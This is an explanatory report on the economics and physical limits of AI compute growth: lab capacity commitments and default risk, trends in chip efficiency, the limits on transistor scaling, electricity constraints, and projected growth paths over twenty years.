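Suppose an AI lab with revenue of $70 billion a year spends 57% of it on compute, as Anthropic does. If it expected sales to triple, it would rent capacity for about $120 billion a year. If sales then rose only by half, to $105 billion, the rent alone would exceed revenue by $15 billion. If it had instead ordered enough capacity for sales of $105 billion and demand had tripled, it would have turned away $105 billion of business but remained solvent. A cautious company therefore orders only enough for the next stage of growth.

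Patel says Anthropic deliberately ordered less computing capacity than it thought it might need, then had to go to less established providers and pay more to get it at short notice. OpenAI signed much larger deals. Suppliers doubted it could pay, and for about four months they refused to sign more deals with it, until it raised new money.

Lenders also release money in steps. The investors financing Anthropic's TPUs are paying out in about 16 stages as the hardware arrives, so they never have much more at stake than the value of the equipment they could seize.

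The steps overlap, however, so a company has already committed money to the next step by the time it learns that one has failed to pay for itself. Patel points out that part of this year's capex pays for datacentres that will open in 2027 and for deposits on gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

### If growth stopped suddenly

UBS says it would worry about a turning point if capacity began to grow faster than demand, the laboratories' revenue growth slowed significantly, or cloud companies' machines became less busy. Anthropic's quarterly growth has slowed, but cloud demand hasn't. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% over the year to the third quarter, and Amazon's cloud business grew 37%, its fastest pace in more than four years.

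If demand stopped growing, new capacity would keep opening for two or three years. Owners would finish most of the sites under construction, because finishing a nearly complete datacentre costs little compared with what it can earn. Two more years of building at the 2026 pace of about 25 GW a year would double the world's AI capacity, from 45–50 GW to roughly 100 GW of facility power.

If capacity doubled and customers spent no more, each gigawatt of IT power would earn half as much, $5–6.5 billion a year. Only the top of that range would cover the yearly cost of a gigawatt with five-year servers, which is $6.2 billion before interest, so many owners would lose money. They would still keep the machines running, because electricity costs only about $0.4 billion a year per gigawatt. Financial losses could therefore be severe while compute remained abundant and became much cheaper to rent.

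The laboratories would suffer first, because the rent they pay for computing capacity is fixed. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion of it due within 12 months. Its revenue over those 12 months would be $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. About half of the commitments fall due by the end of 2030, so payments would average nearly $120 billion a year after the first 12 months. If revenue stayed flat, the $107 billion raised in November would cover the shortfall for about two years, not counting salaries and other costs.

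If Anthropic then defaulted on its TPU leases, Broadcom could take them over or arrange a sale of the hardware. The unprotected lenders would take the first losses, and Broadcom would have to cover up to $29 billion of the protected lenders' losses. A sale would come at a bad time, because other owners would be trying to sell similar machines. Orders that suppliers had not started to fill would be the easiest to cancel or renegotiate, so the effect on construction would be greatest two or three years after the money stopped.

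## Whether better hardware alone can sustain growth after spending levels off

Once spending levels off, compute can grow only through better chips and small further increases in spending. Forecasters who expect this usually put the later growth at about 1.4 to 1.55 times a year, assuming chips keep improving at roughly their recent rate. Chips may not keep improving that fast, because designers can't repeat some of their past gains.

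### How fast chips have improved

Epoch AI measures hardware price-performance by dividing the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by their cost in constant 2025 dollars. From 2023 to 2025, price-performance rose 49% a year (90% range 36–66%). The growth was uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then nearly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Epoch AI's older estimates are lower. They compare GPU models (GPUs are the type of chip that Nvidia makes) without counting how many of each people bought. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's study of GPU trends, its hardware database and *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), with doubling times converted to yearly rates.

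| Measure | Chips | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 49% |
| Computing per dollar | GPUs for machine learning | 39% |
| Computing per dollar | all GPUs | 32% |
| Computing per dollar | leading AI chips | 30% |
| Computing per watt | leading AI chips | 40% |
| Computing per watt | GPUs for machine learning | 26% |

The 49% annual rate is probably too high for a long forecast. It covers only three years, one of which included the jump to Blackwell. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside customer would pay. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also 49% a year, but that includes the one-time gain from introducing tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A rate of 35% a year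 is a reasonable middle estimate.

### The end of Dennard scaling

For decades, smaller transistors made chips faster without making them hotter. Robert Dennard of IBM described why in 1974, and engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is:

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30%. Its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value, its voltage can fall to 0.7, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching speed, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4 = 0.48 of the old value. The transistor also takes up 0.49 of the old area, so a chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors and draws about the same power.

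This stopped working in the mid-2000s. According to *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, engineers could no longer lower the voltage without too much leakage and noise. If the voltage stays fixed, each transistor still uses 98% as much power after the same 30% shrink, so a chip with twice as many transistors draws about twice the power.

Nvidia's recent chips show the effect. The A100 of 2020 has 54.2 billion transistors and a rated power of 400 watts, or 7.4 billionths of a watt for each transistor. Rubin, which began shipping in 2026, has 336 billion transistors and a rated power of 2,300 watts, or 6.8 billionths of a watt each. Six years of smaller transistors cut the power per transistor by only 7%. (Nvidia originally announced 1,800 watts for Rubin, and Tom's Hardware reported that it raised the figure to stay well ahead of a competing AMD chip.)

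### What has driven gains since then

Most of the improvement has come from changing how chips calculate. Bill Dally's *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down a roughly 5,000-fold gain in the speed of a single Nvidia chip over 12 years:

- shorter number formats, such as 4 bits instead of 32: 32-fold
- instructions that do more work at a time: 12.5-fold
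- smaller transistors: 3-fold
- sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero: 2-fold
- larger chips: 2-fold

Smaller transistors account for about 13% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. They contributed a 3-fold gain over 12 years, or about 9.6% a year. An earlier version of the breakdown, in Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog, gives 2.5-fold over ten years, which is the same rate.

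Better chip instructions are an example of an improvement that runs out. A chip uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to fetch and decode each instruction. When an instruction did only one 16-bit multiplication and addition, which takes 1.5 picojoules, the overhead was 20 times the useful work. Newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers, which takes 160 picojoules, and Dally puts their overhead at 16% of the useful work. Removing the remaining overhead would save only about 14% of the energy.

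Shorter numbers make chips more efficient because the circuitry for a multiplication grows with roughly the square of the number of bits. A 4-bit multiplication therefore needs about a sixteenth as many transistors as a 16-bit one. Models can still work at this lower precision if designers choose the number formats carefully, but there is little left to cut below 4 bits.

### From the A100 to Rubin

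The specifications below come from Nvidia's A100 datasheet, its description of the A100's design and its Rubin product page. Rubin's transistor count comes from the hardware site Wccftech, and its rated power comes from the Japanese bank MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026).

| | A100 (2020) | Rubin (2026) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 54.2 billion | 336 billion | 6.2 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 312 trillion | 4,000 trillion | 12.8 |
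| 8-bit operations per second | 624 trillion | 17,500 trillion | 28 |
| Memory speed | 2.0 terabytes a second | 19.2 terabytes a second | 9.4 |
| Rated power | 400 W | 2,300 W | 5.75 |

Rubin can also train models with 4-bit numbers, at 35,000 trillion operations a second. That is 112 times the A100's 16-bit speed, and the increase comes from four factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Whether it can happen again |
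|---|---|---|
| Two dies in one package | 2 | Yes, but each extra die adds its own cost and power |
| More transistors on each die | 3.1 | Yes, more slowly each time |
| More 16-bit arithmetic from each transistor | 2.07 | Mostly not |
| 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 8.75 | At most two more halvings, to 2 bits and 1 bit |

Changing the number format accounted for nearly half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Nvidia put two dies in each package because the machines that print chips can't make a die much larger than the A100's 826 square millimetres. In 2025 it announced a four-die version, Rubin Ultra, for late 2027. These packages make it easier to connect many chips, but they don't make computing much cheaper, since the buyer pays for all the silicon.

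The gain in work per watt depends on the number format. Rubin does 2.2 times as much work per watt as the A100 at 16 bits, an improvement of 14% a year, and 4.9 times as much at 8 bits, or 30% a year. The 16-bit figure slightly understates Rubin's improvement, because customers have moved to shorter formats and Nvidia now devotes less of the chip to longer ones.

Nvidia's planning figures look better than these. Nvidia says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which is 2,500 watts per chip including servers and cooling. If every chip drew its rated 2,300 watts, only 200 watts per chip would be left for the rest of the site. Nvidia therefore probably expects the chips to run well below their rated power, and so below their peak speed.

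Memory and networking also limit how much useful work a chip does. From the A100 to the B300, arithmetic speed grew about 64% a year and memory speed about 31%, according to *Can the Cloud Drive?* (2026), a study of computing for self-driving cars. After five years at those rates, a chip can do three times as much arithmetic for each byte it can fetch from memory. Rubin narrows the gap because its memory is more than twice as fast as Blackwell's.

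Better memory and networking can make real gains larger than the specifications suggest. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, reported early tests in which Rubin systems running DeepSeek R1 produced 5.4 times as much output per megawatt as GB200 systems and 5 times as much per dollar. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic speed per watt is only about 1.8 times the GB200's, so most of the gain probably came from memory, networking, lower-precision numbers and software. Nvidia advertises up to 10 times the output per megawatt, but for a different model.

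Predictions that memory will stop progress have failed before. A 2023 calculation in Asterisk magazine put growth in training compute by 2030 at no more than three-fold, assuming that memory kept improving at its past rate and developers would at most double the time spent moving data. By February 2025, Grok 3 had already used more than five times GPT-4's training compute. Chipmakers had stacked more memory next to the processor, and developers had found ways to move less data.

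### Whether Moore's law still holds

Whether Moore's law still holds depends on the definition. Transistors per package rose 6.2-fold from the A100 to Rubin, doubling every 2.3 years, which nearly matches the law. But one of those doublings came from adding a second die rather than from shrinking the transistors. Transistors per die doubled only every 3.7 years.

Moore's law ended in about 2011 if measured by the cost of a transistor, according to industry estimates that Asterisk cites. Transistors in newer generations have cost more. Computing per dollar still doubles every 1.7 years in Epoch AI's newest estimate, faster than the two years of Moore's law. That speed depends on the changes in number formats and chip design. Epoch AI found that without tensor cores and shorter numbers, each chip's operations per second grew only about 20% a year.

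### More researchers for each doubling

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared progress in several industries with the research effort behind it. It measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so research effort had to grow about 7% a year to keep progress steady.

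The same numbers also support a more hopeful reading. Research effort rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, which is a high return. On this reading, progress slows only if research effort stops growing fast enough.

Chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so research would tend to grow more slowly once spending levels off. If research effort grew 3% a year instead of 7%, the same ratio implies that chips would eventually improve about 16% a year, down from 35–40%. The slowdown would be gradual, and chip companies could delay it by spending a larger share of their revenue on research.

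### Physical limits and their dates

Asterisk reported two limits on how small transistors can get. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry's international roadmap, expected printing circuits with light to reach its limit around 2029. A 2015 estimate put the shortest workable gate in a silicon transistor at 4 to 5 nanometres, because heat would randomly switch transistors with shorter gates on and off. Asterisk expected the industry to reach that length by 2030. Other materials might allow smaller transistors, but researchers have so far made these only in laboratories.

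The industry's 2022 roadmap forecast even less, with the distance between neighbouring gates shrinking from 48 nanometres in the 3-nanometre generation to 38 in 2037. If the other dimension shrank by the same proportion, a chip would hold 1.6 times as many transistors, an increase of about 3% a year. Any further increase would have to come from stacking transistors, which makes heat harder to remove.

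Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient conventional chips could ever become. (CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors.) They added up the two main ways a chip uses energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

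Physics limits how little energy a switch can use. Erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, the Landauer limit, and a reliable circuit needs at least ten times that. A 4-bit multiplication needs at least 30 switches, or perhaps 3,000 with the surrounding control circuits. Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range and drew values at random many times. Their central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, and they concluded that efficiency has an even chance of stalling before it reaches 207 times that of an H100.

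The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation). It mostly leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from separate memory, so real chips will probably fall short of it.

At 4 bits, Rubin performs 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 1/300 of the central estimate of the limit. At 8 bits, after the same adjustment for longer numbers, it reaches about 1/150 of the limit. If efficiency improves by 35% a year, chips would reach the limit in 17 to 19 years, between 2043 and 2045. If the limit were five times lower, they would reach it about five years sooner.

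In two published forecasts, progress slows before then. Dally predicted in 2024 that better sparsity, number formats and data movement would bring about another 10-fold gain in hardware efficiency. At 40% a year, that gain would take until about 2031. *Can the Cloud Drive?* assumes that chips will be about 7 times as fast in 2030 as in 2025 and 56 times as fast in 2040, which means speed grows by 48% a year until 2030 and by 23% a year after that.

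### Three paths over twenty years

Small differences in yearly growth lead to very large differences in compute over two decades. The table compares three paths for the compute that buyers add each year. In the two slower paths, spending grows 3% a year, in line with the world economy.

| Path | Growth per year | Time to double | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace, 4 times a year | 300% | 6 months | about 1 trillion-fold |
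| Hardware improves 35% a year | 39% | 2.1 years | about 700-fold |
| Hardware improves 10% a year | 13% | 5.5 years | about 12-fold |

The first figure is 4²⁰, or 1.1 trillion. The others are (1.35 × 1.03)²⁰ = 730 and (1.10 × 1.03)²⁰ = 12. If hardware kept improving by 49% a year, Epoch AI's newest estimate, total growth over the 20 years would be about 5,000-fold.

Scaling as people have known it since 2020 continues only if compute keeps growing four-fold a year. No method now in view could sustain that for 20 years. With hardware improving 35% a year, spending would have to grow nearly three-fold a year, and at that rate AI capex would rise from about 0.85% of world output now to 100% in four and a half years.

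On the 35% path, compute doubles every 2.1 years, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. The claim that scaling can continue for decades as Moore's law did is right if it refers to growth at this pace. The path is also close to the growth rate behind Nesov's estimate that the next 2,000-fold increase will take until 2050. But it would be a sharp slowdown for companies used to four- or five-fold growth.

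This path is also less cautious than it looks. Over 20 years it needs hardware 400 times better than today's, while the central physical limit leaves room for 150 to 300 times. Cheaper chips could make up the difference. Ho and colleagues noted that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 but used only about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so the chip's price was most of the cost of computing. If competition removed Nvidia's margins, the same money would buy up to 2.5 times as many chips. Even then, the path would use nearly everything that conventional technology is likely to offer. Spending that grows 3% a year also may not pay for the extra researchers that steady progress has needed. If hardware progress slowed to 16% a year at once, compute would grow about 35-fold in total, so a gradual slowdown would end somewhere between 35-fold and 700-fold.

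On the 10% path, the gains from number formats and chip design run out, and hardware improves only through smaller transistors, at the rate Dally measured. Scaling would continue in the weakest sense, since compute would still grow 12-fold over 20 years. The compute used in the largest training runs has recently grown that much in about a year and a half.

These figures describe yearly purchases. The total stock of chips would grow somewhat more, because most of today's stock was bought in the last two years and owners would keep adding to it before many chips wore out. If chips last five years, this extra growth is less than a factor of two.

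### The electricity limit

The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW of facility power, while the world generates about 3,500 GW of electricity on average. If AI capacity doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of the world's present generation by the middle of 2029. At the end of 2030 it would be 960 GW, more than three times Gartner's forecast for all datacentres. It would match the world's present generation near the end of 2032.

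The date depends slightly on the assumptions. AI datacentres draw 60–80% of their facility power on average, so at 70% their consumption would equal world generation about half a year later. Growth of 1.9-fold a year, the recent rate, would cause a similar delay. World generation will also grow, but at a few per cent a year this would delay the date by only months.

The largest training runs of mid-2025 drew about 125 MW. If training compute grew four-fold a year, energy efficiency improved 1.4-fold a year, and runs got no longer, the power needed for the largest run would grow 2.9-fold a year and reach the world's entire electricity supply by 2035.

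Better chips can delay the limit on AI compute growth but not remove it. The AI chips sold by the end of 2026 will need about 55 GW, and the world now generates 64 times that much power. Nvidia's Rubin chips do roughly 1.7 times as much work per watt as the average of those chips, and conventional technology might allow a further 150- to 300-fold improvement. Together, these allow a 16,000- to 33,000-fold increase in the world's AI compute if AI uses all the electricity generated today. At four-fold growth a year, AI would reach that limit in a little over seven years.

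The price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so level spending buys about the same number of gigawatts each year. Spending of $1 trillion a year adds 20 to 33 GW, and if servers last five years, total capacity levels off at around 140 GW. With 3% annual growth, it would reach about 250 GW after 20 years, equivalent to 7% of the electricity the world generates today.

### Ways round the limits

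**New computing technologies.** Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to conventional digital chips. They excluded analog chips, which represent numbers as continuous quantities such as voltages; optical chips, which compute with light; chips that calculate inside the memory; and reversible circuits, which recover most of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. Any of these could in principle exceed the limit.

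Developers of new kinds of chip argue that current designs waste most of the hardware's capability. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) proposes chips that calculate using the natural behaviour of their components, instead of forcing them to imitate exact digital logic. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds that researchers have barely explored designing AI models and chips together, because they have designed models to suit existing GPUs. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) sets a goal of making efficiency 1,000 times better within ten years, which would mean doubling it every year.

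That is a target, not a forecast, and it counts improvements in software as well as chips. Asterisk noted in 2023 that light-based components can't be packed densely, because the channels that carry the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide. Most of the memory technologies that Veedrac expected to replace DRAM have not arrived. Even if a new technology gave a 1,000-fold gain, it would sustain four-fold annual growth for only five years. The same gain would sustain 35% annual growth for 23 years, so new technologies matter far more to the slower path.

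The orbiting datacentres that Elon Musk proposes would get enough sunlight to remove the electricity limit. A one-gigawatt datacentre would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. It would also need around 0.7 square kilometres of radiators, because a machine in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it.

Moving datacentres to space would do little to ease the limits on money or chips. A gigawatt of IT power on the ground costs about $12 billion for the building, land and utility works, and about $2 billion for five years of electricity. The servers and networks cost $26 billion in either place, so a move could save at most about $14 billion per gigawatt. If a satellite weighed 10 kilograms for each kilowatt, a gigawatt would weigh 10,000 tonnes, and launches would have to cost less than $1,400 a kilogram for the move to save money, even before counting the panels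 and radiators. Space could matter a great deal if AI ever needs terawatts, but it can't restore four-fold growth once spending has levelled off.

AI systems could supply the growing research effort that chip progress needs. By the historical ratio, ten times the effort would eventually make chips about 100,000 times better, far beyond the physical limit for conventional ones. With that much research effort, progress would depend on physics, slow experiments, and how quickly companies could build factories. Conventional chips would then reach their limit sooner, and AI could take chips past it only by making one of the new technologies work.

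AI may speed up progress in software more easily than in hardware, because software needs no factories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) forecasts that growth in physical compute will run into limits within about a decade. It gives roughly even odds that AI systems improving their own software would set off accelerating progress. Developers would then get more from the same chips, so AI could keep improving quickly while compute grew slowly.

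If AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, spending on compute could grow at that rate without taking a larger share of output. If hardware also improved 35% a year, compute would grow 1.76-fold a year, or about 77,000-fold over 20 years. By then the AI industry would need about five times today's world electricity generation, and compute would still be 14 million times smaller than if it had grown four-fold every year.
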